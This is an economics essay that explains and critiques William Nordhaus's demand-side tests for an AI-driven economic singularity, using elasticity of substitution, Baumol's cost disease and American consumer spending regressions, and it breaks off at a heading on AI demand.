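# Nordhaus's demand-side tests for an approaching economic singularity

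## What Nordhaus asked, and the economic terms involved

The Yale economist William Nordhaus uses "Singularity" to mean a sharp, self-reinforcing rise in economic growth. Some computer scientists expect computing and artificial intelligence to cause one. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed looking for signs of it in ordinary American statistics on prices, spending and income. He revised the working paper in January 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. Most of his tests examine whether machines are replacing labour in production. The demand-side tests examine whether households spend a growing share of their money on the things that computing makes cheap.

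### The hypothesis and Nordhaus's reply

The case for a Singularity begins with the falling price of computing. In the revised draft of the same title, Nordhaus (2017) put the average fall in the cost of a standard computation at 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, after inflation. A literal fall of 53% every year for 74 years would shrink the cost by a factor of about 10²⁴, but the vertical scale of Nordhaus's chart spans a factor of only 10¹⁶. The chart fits better if 53% is the yearly growth in the amount of computing a dollar buys, which corresponds to a price fall of about 35% a year. Even on that reading, a dollar in 2014 bought nearly 50 trillion times as much computing as a dollar in 1940.

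Those who expect a Singularity extend this line into the future. They expect cheap machines to match the raw capacity of the human brain, which Nordhaus put at around 10¹⁸ computations a second, and later to surpass people at every kind of intellectual work. Since that includes designing machines, the machines could then improve themselves, which the mathematician Irving Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Nordhaus restated this as a claim that, past some boundary, improvements cascade through the economy and output grows faster and faster. His working threshold was output growth of more than 20% a year, a rate that doubles an economy in less than four years. American total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for, was 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014.

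An economic singularity could mean that output becomes infinite at some finite date, or only that its growth rate keeps rising. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus does not separate the two cases. In his own growth model, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. The distinction matters little for interpreting statistics, because the 20% threshold applies in either case.

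Nordhaus replies to the enthusiasts that cheap computing has "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth". Consumers cannot eat what their iPhones put out, he wrote, and factories need labour, energy and raw materials as well as information. The growth rate of the whole economy is an average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by the money spent on each. Computers made up about 2% of American consumer spending in 2000, so if they improve by 10% a year, they add about 0.2 percentage points to the growth of consumption. At that rate of improvement, they will add more only if their share of spending rises.

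### Prices, shares and substitution

Suppose a household spends $60 a month, half on 6 gigabytes of phone data at $5 each and half on 3 haircuts at $10 each. The *expenditure share* of data is then 50%. A good's *relative price* is its price divided by the average price of all consumption. If the price of data halves to $2.50, the relative price of data falls, and the relative price of haircuts rises even though they still cost $10.

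Whether data's share of spending rises or falls depends on how readily the household replaces haircuts with data. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of quantities bought of two goods when their price ratio changes by one per cent. At the old prices, the household bought two gigabytes for every haircut. At the new prices, with the same $60, it would buy the following.

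| σ | Gigabytes | Haircuts | Gigabytes per haircut | Spending on data | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | $20 | 33% |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 4 | $30 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 8 | $40 | 67% |

In every row the household buys more data than the 6 gigabytes it started with. Rapid growth in the use of a cheap product is therefore not evidence that its share of spending is rising. When σ is zero, the household keeps to its fixed proportion of two to one, so it uses part of the money it saves on data to buy more haircuts. When σ is two, it gives up a haircut to buy still more data.

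The dividing line is at σ = 1 because spending is price times quantity. When data gets 1% cheaper relative to haircuts, the quantity of data relative to haircuts rises by σ%, so spending on data relative to haircuts changes by roughly (σ − 1)%. When σ is one, the larger quantity exactly offsets the lower price. Economists call substitution *elastic* when σ is above one, so the good that gets cheaper gains share of spending, and *inelastic* when σ is below one, so it loses share.

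The example leaves out two complications of real data. First, a price cut makes the household richer, and the table assumes that the household spreads the gain over both goods in proportion. Real families that grow richer may turn to travel or private schooling regardless of what happens to prices. Economists call this an *income effect*, and it can raise or lower a good's share of spending without any substitution. Second, products change. If this year's phone has a better camera than last year's but the same price, it is in effect cheaper. A *quality-adjusted price*, the price of a fixed level of performance, accounts for this. Both complications are serious for *information goods*, which are goods and services whose main content is computing or communication, such as computers, internet access and AI services. Nordhaus calls everything else "stuff".

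### Baumol's cost disease and its reverse

Economists had studied shifting spending shares long before anyone applied them to AI, and mostly found that the shifts slow growth. In the 1960s William Baumol and his co-authors described what is now called *Baumol's cost disease*. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it ever did, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where output per worker has grown, so concerts become relatively expensive. If people keep buying concerts, nursing and teaching in roughly the old proportion to manufactured goods, they spend a growing share of their money on industries that hardly improve, and average growth slows. Suppose one industry improves by 4% a year and another not at all. Total growth is 2% when spending is split evenly between them, but 1% once the stagnant industry takes three quarters of spending. Baumol, Sue Anne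 Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff concluded in 1985 that postwar America had followed this path, with real output proportions fairly constant and the spending share of stagnant services rising steeply. Nordhaus objected in 2015 that their old-style output indexes had biased the calculation, but he kept the mechanism.

Nordhaus also described the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. In his two-sector illustration, the economy makes only information, which improves very fast, and handicrafts, which barely improve. If consumers substitute inelastically between them, handicrafts come to dominate spending and total growth falls towards the rate in handicrafts. If they substitute elastically, information comes to dominate and total growth rises towards the rate in information. Nordhaus called this second outcome "cost euphoria" and later "growth euphoria". The technology is the same in both cases,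 and only consumers' tastes differ. He found that American spending leaned slightly towards the cost disease.

### What people buy and how firms produce

Nordhaus applied the same arithmetic separately to households, which substitute between goods (the demand side), and to firms, which substitute between inputs (the supply side). The firms' inputs are labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and *information capital*, meaning computers, software and similar equipment, which a fast-improving technology produces. If the elasticity of substitution between these inputs is above one, information capital takes a growing share of all inputs. Because the economy produces information capital, more output also means more information capital, which raises output further. Households' purchases of cheap data create no such feedback. In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10%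 a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a similar threshold for production in general. Capital accumulation can sustain long-run growth by itself only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is above one, and in some models the threshold is higher.

Nordhaus's disagreement with Herbert Simon shows how much depends on this elasticity. Simon, a pioneer of both computer science and economics, wrote in 1965 that computers would, within his own time, be able to do anything a man can do. But he expected productivity only to keep rising, without accelerating greatly. Nordhaus thinks these predictions are inconsistent, because if computers can do everything that people do, they are close substitutes for labour, and productivity should accelerate greatly.

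Nordhaus ran six tests of the supply-side mechanism on American data. In the 2017 draft, four were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive. The two positive tests showed that capital's share of national income and information capital's share of all capital have both risen. Extending these two trends in a straight line, he put the 20% threshold about a century away or further. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

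The estimate of a century is rough. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. In the American economy that share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and Nordhaus calculated that it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. That was about 85 years away when he wrote, and his summary table rounds it up to 100. He called such projection "clearly a primitive exercise", and a straight line does seem a poor way to date a process that is supposed to speed up. The economist Robin Hanson, who discussed the 2015 draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, accepted that the data had gone against most of the model's predictions, but added that this was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity.

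### How the paper changed between versions

Nordhaus gave the demand side a smaller role as he revised his paper. In September 2015 he wrote that a Singularity "can arise from either the demand or the supply side", and he headed the section on consumers "demand-side Singularity". In January 2017 he changed the heading to "demand-side growth euphoria" and added that high substitutability among consumers "does not lead to a Singularity". He now wrote that unbounded growth can come only from elastic substitution in production.

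Nordhaus changed the label without changing the model. Both drafts contain the same two-sector example, in which total growth rises towards the growth rate of the information sector and levels off there. The 2015 label was too strong for that result. The 2017 label is right if Singularity means growth without an upper limit, but it fits less well with the 20% threshold, which Nordhaus kept. If consumers moved nearly all their spending to goods whose productivity rose by 30% a year, consumption would eventually grow by nearly 30% a year, even if no machines had replaced workers in the sense of the supply-side model. This case does not arise in his own example, where the information sector improves by 10% a year.

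The list of tests also changed. In 2015 the summary table had seven rows, one for consumers and six for production. By 2017 the consumer test was still in the text but no longer in the table, and new tests had replaced two of the production tests.

| Test | 2015 draft | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards fast-improving industries (demand side) | Negative | Not listed |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | Negative |
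| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, about 100 years off | Positive, about 100 years off |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, over 100 years off | Positive, over 100 years off |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | Negative | Not listed |
| Wage growth rises | Negative | Not listed |
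| σ between capital and labour is above one | Not listed | Ambiguous |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology, because official figures miss improvements in it | Not listed | Negative |

When the article came out in 2021, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised it using the older set of six tests from 2015, which includes capital prices and wages.

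In the published article, Nordhaus (2021) is more cautious about his conclusion than in the drafts but claims more for his tests. The opening pages, which a blogger reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), keep the figure of 53% a year for 1940 to 2014. Nordhaus now calls his conclusion that the Singularity is not near "tentative", and he describes the tests as ones "that can give early warning signs" rather than as a "running scoreboard", the drafts' phrase. Papers that cite the published version associate it with the supply side. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) refers to its "supply-side singularity", and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes from it the estimate of 100 years or more until growth reaches 20%. The term "demand-side Singularity" comes from the 2015 draft, and "growth euphoria" from the 2017 draft.

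The consumer spending data in Nordhaus's demand-side tests probably end around 2013, as they do in the 2015 draft, well before households could buy a subscription to an AI model. The files that accompany the article, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), include two spreadsheets and a statistical workfile labelled "baumol", all last modified in June 2014. Only the short program that goes with them has a later date, August 2019.

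## How consumer substitution changes the rate of growth

The cost disease and growth euphoria are two outcomes of one small model, which Nordhaus set out in an appendix to his 2017 draft.

### The two-sector model

The economy makes two consumer goods, information and handicrafts. Both are made from the same input, which we can think of as hours of work. An hour yields A₁ units of information or A₂ units of handicrafts. A₁ grows at a constant rate h₁, and A₂ at a lower constant rate h₂. Firms compete, so each good sells for what it costs to make. Consumers substitute between the goods with a constant elasticity σ, and their tastes are *homothetic*, which means that at given prices, a household with twice the income buys twice as much of each good.

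If an hour costs w, a unit of information costs w/A₁ and a unit of handicrafts w/A₂. The price of information relative to handicrafts therefore falls at the rate h₁ − h₂, and its relative quantity rises σ times as fast. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the expenditure shares of information and handicrafts:

growth of s₁/s₂ = σ(h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) = (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

Total consumption needs an index, and Nordhaus uses the Törnqvist index, which weights the growth of each good by its current share of spending. Output of information grows at h₁ plus the growth of the hours spent on making it, and the same holds for handicrafts with h₂. Because goods sell at cost, a good's share of spending equals its share of all hours. Hours that move from handicrafts to information therefore add as much to one side of the weighted average as they take from the other. For a fixed total of hours, this leaves:

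growth of consumption = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂

If total hours also grow, their growth rate comes on top.

Growth falls towards h₂ when σ is below one and rises towards h₁ when σ is above one. If σ equals one, the shares and the growth rate stay constant.

The measured growth rate can depend heavily on the choice of index. Suppose σ is 0.5, h₁ is 10% and h₂ is zero. Purchases of information eventually grow by 5% a year, and purchases of handicrafts hardly grow at all. A fixed-price index, which values both at the starting year's prices, would show growth of nearly 5%, although households by then spend almost nothing on information. The Törnqvist index would show growth near zero. Baumol's studies used fixed-price indexes.

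Growth euphoria may also require consumers to buy less from slow-improving sectors, not just more information. Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, analyzed a version with any number of sectors and found that output in slow-improving sectors may fall when σ is above one. With σ at 1.25, h₁ at 10% and h₂ at zero, households would eventually buy 2.5% fewer handicrafts each year, unless total hours grew fast enough to offset the decline.

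### Nordhaus's worked example

Nordhaus illustrates this with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25 and computer prices that fall 10% a year relative to other prices. The ratio of computers' share of spending to the share of everything else then grows by 0.25 × 10% = 2.5% a year. At that rate, computers' share would rise from 2% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later, which he wrote is "almost exactly the actual pattern" for those years. The match does not establish that σ was 1.25, because rising incomes or new uses for computers could have raised the share by the same amount.

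Other values of σ, with everything else unchanged, give very different paths.

| σ | Share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long-run growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0% a year |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.2% a year |
| 1.25 | 2.6% | 6.6% | 20% | 10% a year |
| 2 | 5.3% | 75% | 99.8% | 10% a year |

Nordhaus's calculation covers only ten years. At the same rates, with a σ of 1.25, information would take about 68 years to reach 10% of spending and 156 years to reach 50%. With a σ of 2, it would reach 50% in about 39 years. Information's share follows an S-shaped path and rises fastest when spending is evenly split, but even then it gains only about 0.6 percentage points a year if σ is 1.25.

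Nordhaus says consumption growth rises from 1.20% to 1.26% a year over the decade, but the formula with h₂ at zero gives 0.20% and 0.26%. The missing percentage point has to come from other goods. His figures match the formula exactly if other goods improve by 1% a year and computers by 11%, which keeps the gap between them at ten points. Either way, the shift in spending raises annual growth by 0.06 percentage points over ten years.

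In Ngai and Pissarides's algebra, the yearly change in the growth rate equals σ − 1 times the variance of productivity growth across sectors, with each sector weighted by its share of spending. For two goods, this is (σ − 1)s₁s₂(h₁ − h₂)². The acceleration is very small among ordinary industries, where productivity grows by roughly 2% a year, because the squared gaps are tiny. But if the gap between two sectors doubles, the acceleration quadruples.

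### Why growth has a ceiling

Consumption per hour of work grows at a weighted average of rates, so it cannot grow faster than the highest of them, h₁, however readily consumers substitute. A higher σ only brings the economy to that rate sooner. In Nordhaus's example, the limit is 10% a year.

Production has no such ceiling when the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information capital and labour is above one. Once information capital does nearly all the work, output is proportional to the stock of capital times its productivity. Output growth then equals h, the yearly improvement in capital's productivity, plus the growth of the stock, which is saved output divided by the existing stock. Suppose h is 10%, people save 20% of output, and a year's output is worth half the capital stock. The stock then grows by 10% a year and output by 20%. Ten years later each unit of capital yields 2.7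 times as much output, so the same saving rate expands the stock by 27% a year. Output then grows by 37% a year, and its growth rate keeps rising.

The two-sector model has no capital, but adding it would raise the limit on growth without removing it. Ngai and Pissarides gave every sector both capital and labour, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them, and had one sector, manufacturing, build the machines. In their model, steady progress in machine-building adds a constant amount to consumption growth. If capital earns a third of income and manufacturing productivity grows by 2% a year, that amount is one percentage point. Capital also raises the lowest rate to which growth can fall. Baumol, whose 1967 model left out capital, expected growth to fall towards zero, whereas Ngai and Pissarides found steady growth when they measured output in units of manufactured goods.

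Consumption growth can pass Nordhaus's 20% threshold even if its rate is bounded. If information improves by 30% a year and handicrafts by 1%, growth passes the threshold once information takes about 66% of spending. If information starts at 2% of spending, this takes about 63 years when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1.25 and about 16 years when σ is 2. If h₁, the rate at which information improves, is below 20%, consumer substitution alone can never push growth past the threshold.

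### Many goods

With many goods and a single σ, the ratio of any two shares still follows the two-good formula. When σ is above one, a good gains share of spending as long as its productivity grows faster than the spending-weighted average. That average rises as spending shifts, so a good that improves at a moderate pace can gain share for decades and then lose it. Eventually, only the fastest-improving good keeps a noticeable share.

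σ is unlikely to be the same for every pair of goods. Ngai and Pissarides use the example of typewriters and electronic word processors, which are close substitutes, so the fast-improving product takes sales from the other. They expect σ to be below one between broad groups of goods. Word processors can then replace typewriters even while households spend a shrinking share of their budgets on writing machines as a whole. Total growth depends on a product's share of all spending, and sales gained from its closest substitute are weak evidence about that share.

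To handle many goods, Nordhaus replaces σ with each good's *price elasticity*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the good's own price falls by 1%. If a good's relative price falls by 10% a year, its share grows each year by about 10% times the amount by which its price elasticity exceeds one. The threshold for gaining share is still one, and for goods with small shares the price elasticity is close to σ. For example, with σ at 1.25 and a share of 2%, the price elasticity is 1.245. He adds that, strictly speaking, a single sector with rapidly falling prices would be enough if it took over all of consumption.

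Nordhaus's formula uses prices, while the theory starts from productivity, and the two don't always move together. If sellers of information keep part of their cost savings as profit, prices fall by less than costs. Sectors also use capital in different proportions, so a change in wages relative to the cost of capital shifts relative prices without any technical progress. Ngai and Pissarides show that relative shares still respond to relative prices by the same rule in that case. But a falling price is then weaker evidence of fast productivity growth.

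### Income effects

Homothetic tastes are the least realistic assumption because they leave out income effects. To average over many goods, Nordhaus assumes that income effects are unrelated to price changes, so goods with falling prices are no more or less likely than others to be luxuries.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, dropped homothetic tastes but kept σ constant. They gave each good an income parameter, ε. When σ is below one, a good with an above-average ε is a luxury. In the two-good case, with g for the growth of real consumption as they measure it, their model gives:

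growth of s₁/s₂ = (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂) + (1 − σ)(ε₁ − ε₂)g

If both goods have the same ε, the income term vanishes and the formula reduces to Nordhaus's. If they differ, σ alone no longer determines the outcome. For example, suppose σ is 0.5, information improves by 3% a year and handicrafts by 2%, and ε is 2 for information and 1 for handicrafts. The price term lowers the ratio of shares by 0.5% a year. While handicrafts still dominate spending, g is 2%, so the income term raises the ratio by 1% a year. Information therefore eventually dominates spending, and consumption growth rises from 2% towards 3%, even though substitution is inelastic throughout. Similarly, when σ is above one, a strong enough taste for handicrafts among the rich can keep information from taking over.

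When σ is below one, the faster the price of information falls, the stronger the income effect must be to raise information's share of spending. Suppose information improves by 10% a year and handicrafts by 1%, and handicrafts still take nearly all spending. If σ is 0.5, information gains share only if its *income elasticity*, the percentage rise in purchases when total spending rises by 1%, exceeds that of handicrafts by more than 4.5, which would be extraordinary. If σ is 0.9, a difference of just over 0.9 is enough. Income effects can therefore easily raise information's share when σ is close to one, but can hardly do so when σ is far below one.

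In older models, income effects often faded in the long run because they came from assumptions such as a subsistence need for food, which matters less as people grow rich. Comin and colleagues found that income effects did not fade, either across rich countries or across American households. In their data for 39 countries since the Second World War, income effects account for over 73% of the shift in employment that the estimated model predicts within countries. An earlier study by Timo Boppart, which modeled tastes differently, found that income and price effects contributed about equally. Both results concern broad sectors such as manufacturing and services, whose productivity growth differs far less than that of computers and haircuts, so neither shows that income effects would outweigh price effects for information goods.

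None of this changes the ceiling on growth. The formula s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ follows from costs and hours of work, so it holds regardless of why people choose their basket.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas applies the income effect to automation by AI. He argues that cheap automated goods make people richer, and that richer people want more of the things whose value depends on the person providing them, such as teaching, care and hospitality. The automated sector could then shrink as a share of spending even while households buy more of its output. As evidence, he notes that the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth in 2022, and that the ratio was higher for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Those figures compare households that choose from the same goods in the same year. Over decades, people who grow richer may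 spend the extra money on products that nobody sells today.

### When the elasticity changes

New goods can also change σ itself. A recorded lecture replaces little of what a private tutor does, while software that answers a pupil's questions may replace much more. Suppose σ is 0.75 for twenty years and then 1.25, while information improves by 10% a year and handicrafts don't improve at all. Information's share falls from 2% to 1.2% in the first twenty years, then takes another twenty years to return to 2%. An economist who examined only the first twenty years would be wrong to forecast a permanent cost disease from the inelastic demand they correctly found.

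The elasticity could also fall. Films, games and music take time as well as money, and once they cost next to nothing, a further price cut gives people no more time to enjoy them. Nordhaus wrote of the elasticity between capital and labour that there is "no reason why it should be constant over time", and there is no better reason to expect consumers' elasticity to be constant. The estimate that information would take 156 years to reach half of all spending assumes that σ stays at 1.25 throughout, across several generations of products that do not yet exist.

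## What American household spending shows

Before he wrote about the Singularity, Nordhaus looked for Baumol's cost disease in American data on whole industries from 1948 to 2001 (*Baumol's Diseases*, 2006; journal publication 2008). In industries with stagnant technology, relative prices had risen and relative output had fallen. Buyers had therefore responded to prices, but too weakly to stop these industries from taking a growing share of spending, and the shift lowered overall productivity growth. Nordhaus described the link between slow productivity growth and a rising share as "only marginally statistically significant".

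Industries sell to one another as well as to households, so Nordhaus examined consumption in the Singularity paper. He ran one test on all categories of consumer spending and another on six information sectors.

### All categories since 1929

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles the American national accounts, publishes consumer spending and prices by category back to 1929. Nordhaus used up to 90 categories, which range in size from owner-occupied housing to food provided on the farm. For each category he took the change in relative price and the change in expenditure share over a period, both in logarithms, and fitted a straight line:

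change in ln(share) = a + b × change in ln(relative price)

The slope b estimates 1 − σ. Suppose σ is 0.56 and a category's relative price falls by 10%. Households buy about 5.6% more of it relative to their other purchases but pay 10% less per unit, so its share falls by about 4.4%. The change in share is 0.44 times the change in price, and 0.44 is 1 − 0.56. A positive slope means that substitution is inelastic and categories lose share as their relative prices fall, while a negative slope means that substitution is elastic.

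| Period | Observations | Slope | t-statistic | p-value | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 48 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.28 (corrected) | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 54 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 83 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.714 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | 90 | −0.17 | −1.58 | 0.118 | 1.17 |
| 1929–1969 | 48 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.617 | 0.85 |
| 1969–2012 | 83 | −0.02 | −0.26 | 0.796 | 1.02 |
| 1929–2012 | 48 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 0.047 | 0.56 |
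| Subperiods pooled | 246 | 0.19 | 2.10 | 0.037 | 0.81 |

The t-statistic is the slope divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if the true slope were zero, and economists usually want it below 0.05. In his drafts, Nordhaus gives a p-value of 0.012 for 1929–1948, but the correct value for a t-statistic of 1.10 is about 0.28. He probably copied 0.012 from the row below, where it is correct.

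Nordhaus bases his conclusion on the whole period and the pooled subperiods, which he says give "a clear indication of inelasticity". Both slopes are positive but barely distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for σ is about 0.13 to 0.99 for the whole period and about 0.63 to 0.99 for the pooled data.

The slopes for the subperiods differ by more than chance would usually produce, so there may be no single σ for the whole period. The average of the four slopes, weighted by precision, is almost exactly zero, which corresponds to a σ of one. The slope for 1929–2012 is larger than the slope for either half. This could happen if households took decades to respond to prices, or if something other than prices was moving their spending. The later half also includes 35 more categories.

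The whole-period result barely includes information goods, because its 48 categories are limited to those with spending in 1929, which rules out computers and internet access. Those goods appear only in the later regressions, the latest of which gives a σ of 1.17, with a confidence interval from about 0.96 to 1.38. Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that the sectors with the fastest price declines were also losing a little of their share. This matches the long-run results, but his estimate for the years since 1990 implies that such sectors gained share.

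The estimate for 1990–2013 may depend heavily on one category, information equipment. A simple regression weights categories equally regardless of their share of spending, but those with extreme price changes have more influence on the fitted line. The relative price of information equipment fell by about 21% a year between 1990 and 2012, or roughly 99% in total. Its figures alone imply a σ of 1.22, close to the 1.17 for all categories together.

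### Six information sectors

For the second test, Nordhaus compared the average yearly changes in relative price and expenditure share from 1990 to 2012 for six sectors he called the "new economy". The last column below gives σ for each sector, calculated with the same share formula as one minus the ratio of the change in share to the change in price.

| Sector | Relative price, per year | Expenditure share, per year | Implied σ |
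|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | −2.9% | −1.3% | 0.6 |
| Video equipment | −11.1% | −1.8% | 0.8 |
| Information equipment | −21.1% | +4.7% | 1.2 |
| Internet | −5.4% | +24.7% | 5.6 |
| Telecommunications (probably telephone equipment) | −6.3% | +3.3% | 1.5 |
| Photographic equipment | −3.2% | −6.1% | −0.9 |

The six sectors together gained share in every subperiod, which resembles growth euphoria on a small scale, but only three gained share individually. A straight line fitted to the six points gives a σ of about 1.06, with a standard error of nearly 0.8, so the data are compatible with a wide range of elasticities. Nordhaus likewise found no consistent pattern of elastic demand among the sectors.

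The negative σ for photographic equipment is impossible, because it would mean that households respond to cheaper cameras by buying relatively fewer of them. The likely explanation is that phones replaced cameras. Nordhaus reports that the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 and matched a compact camera that might sell for $100 to $200. A household that stops buying cameras because its phone has one is responding to progress in phones, and the $20 appears in the statistics as spending on telephones.

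The internet figure has the opposite problem, because a σ of 5.6 attributes all of the growth in the spending share to a price decline of 5.4% a year. The share grew 24.7% a year for 22 years, a more than hundredfold increase that was possible only because it started near zero. Hardly any households paid for internet access in 1990, and the service became more useful as more people and businesses went online.

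The other four values come from the same calculation, although they look more reasonable. Information equipment's share nearly tripled while its relative price fell by 99%. Some of that rise may reflect substitution, and some may reflect new uses for computers that households would have paid for even at higher prices. The figures do not separate these effects, so the 1.2 is no more reliable an estimate of σ than the −0.9.

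### The size of the effect

Nordhaus estimated that changing spending shares had lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He said the effect was small because the shares of fast-improving and slow-improving industries had barely changed over the previous two decades.

This estimate is more robust than the estimates of σ because it depends only on how shares changed, not why. It is good evidence that growth euphoria had not begun by about 2012, but weaker evidence about the future, because forecasting requires knowing why the shares changed. If income effects caused the changes, they may not continue when prices next fall.

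The latest share in Nordhaus's paper is for 2015, when telephone equipment, telecommunication services and internet access together made up 2.3% of consumer spending. That figure leaves out computers, video and photography, so it doesn't show whether the share of all six sectors has risen since 2012. The price of telephone equipment was falling by about 8% a year relative to other prices. Even if everything in the group had improved that fast, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to consumption growth.

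### Prices that technology did not move

Nordhaus interprets the slope as 1 − σ by assuming that prices fall when technology improves, that technology does not itself respond to demand, and that other influences on demand are unrelated to technology. Petrol fits the first assumption poorly because its price depends largely on the market for crude oil. When that price rises, people who have to drive to work spend more on petrol. This makes demand look inelastic, but it is weak evidence of how households respond when computing gets cheaper.

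Demand can also move prices. Suppose an ageing population wants more nursing care and nurses are scarce. The price of care and its share of spending rise together, which appears in the regression as inelastic substitution even if no household has responded to a price. The estimated σ is then too low. For smartphones, the estimate may be too high, because growing demand pays for larger factories and more research, which lower the price while the share rises.

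Nordhaus's use of long periods partly solves this problem. Over twenty years or more, colleges can train more nurses, and temporary shortages have little effect on the total change in price. But long periods do not help with the smartphone case, because they also give research and mass production the time they need to bring prices down.

### Richer households

Income effects could produce the same pattern without inelastic substitution. Nordhaus assumes that these effects are unrelated to price changes, but estimates by Comin and colleagues make this doubtful. In their American household data, income elasticities were highest for services, lower for manufactured goods and lowest for agricultural products. Services include many of the stagnant activities, such as teaching and nursing, whose relative prices tend to rise. As people grow richer, they would therefore spend more on some things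 that are becoming relatively expensive, whatever the value of σ.

The bias could be large enough to explain Nordhaus's main result. Suppose σ is one, so that prices have no effect on shares, and that growing incomes add 0.44% a year to a category's share for every 1% a year its relative price rises. The regression would then give a slope of 0.44, the value Nordhaus found for 1929–2012, and he would conclude that σ is 0.56.

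How much of the slope comes from income is uncertain. Using data for rich countries from 1970 to 2005, Comin and colleagues removed the effects of prices and of fixed differences between countries. Income then explained only 20% of the remaining variation in spending on services relative to manufactured goods, and 27% for agricultural products relative to manufactured goods. But the estimated income effects were very similar among American and Indian households, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to one sample.

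Nordhaus's categories are much narrower than these three sectors. When Comin and colleagues divided the economy more finely, they found that income elasticities also differed substantially within manufacturing and within services. The bias for information goods could therefore be in either direction. If computers are luxuries, rising incomes raise their share of spending while their price falls, and demand looks more elastic than it is.

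### Missed improvements in quality

Official price indexes can miss improvements in quality, especially in new products. Nordhaus writes that, as of 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles American consumer prices, made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones. He also cites the economist Jerry Hausman, who estimated that the late inclusion of mobile phones had biased the figures for telecommunications by about 2 percentage points a year over the decade to 1998.

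Such errors don't affect expenditure shares, which depend only on dollars spent, but they do change the implied elasticities. If the true price of internet access fell by 15.4% a year instead of 5.4%, its implied σ would drop from 5.6 to 2.6. If the price of telecommunications in the first row of the table fell by 12.9% instead of 2.9%, its σ would rise from 0.6 to 0.9. For any good that is already getting cheaper, a larger price decline moves the estimate closer to one but never past it. Demand can be misclassified as elastic or inelastic only for a good whose relative price appears to rise but has actually fallen. If official figures missed enough progress in medical treatment, for instance, the growing share spent on medical care would be evidence of elastic demand.

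When statisticians miss improvements in quality, they also understate growth. Nordhaus replied that the understatement must be small because households buy so little information technology. In 2002, households bought 23% of the output of eleven information technology sectors sold in America, and businesses bought the rest. Household purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus assumed that official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, which he considered "surely an upper bound", and calculated that they would then understate aggregate productivity growth by 0.025% a year.

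The correct product is 0.25%. Nordhaus's own calculation from Hausman's estimate confirms the mistake. He multiplied a bias of 2 percentage points by a spending share of 2.3% and got 0.05%, so a bias five times as large cannot have half the effect. Nordhaus wrote that his figure "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown, but the corrected figure is a quarter of the 1.0% a year by which American total factor productivity grew between 2000 and 2014. For consumption alone, the error would be nearly 0.4 percentage points a year, because consumption is only about two thirds of GDP.

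The correction weakens his reply but does not reverse the test's result. A constant error of 0.25 points lowers measured growth by the same amount every year, so it does not change the trend. To hide an acceleration, the error would have to keep growing, either because official figures miss more each year or because households spend more on the affected products.

### Services without a price

A free service has an expenditure share of zero, however much people use it. If a household replaces its road atlas with a free map on a phone, its spending on information falls while its use of information rises. Neither of Nordhaus's tests can detect this substitution towards information goods.

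Nordhaus thinks free phone apps are already priced correctly, though he concedes that this "skirts the issue of consumer surplus", the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. He made one rough estimate of that value, for photographs. The number taken worldwide had grown about twentyfold, and he put the resulting surplus at around $25 billion a year in 2015. That is about a tenth of American spending on the communication group, or roughly 0.2% of all consumer spending. If the gain built up evenly over ten years, it would have added about 0.02 percentage points a year to consumption growth.

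Free services together could be worth much more than photographs alone. Households bear part of their cost, because advertisers pay for many of them and recover the money through the prices of what they sell. In Nordhaus's data, that money counts as spending on products such as cars or shampoo.

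## Whether the tests can warn of growth driven by AI

AI services are information goods whose prices have fallen faster than those of any category in Nordhaus's tables. If demand for them is elastic, their share of spending should rise quickly, and his demand-side tests should detect the rise.

### How buyers respond to cheaper AI

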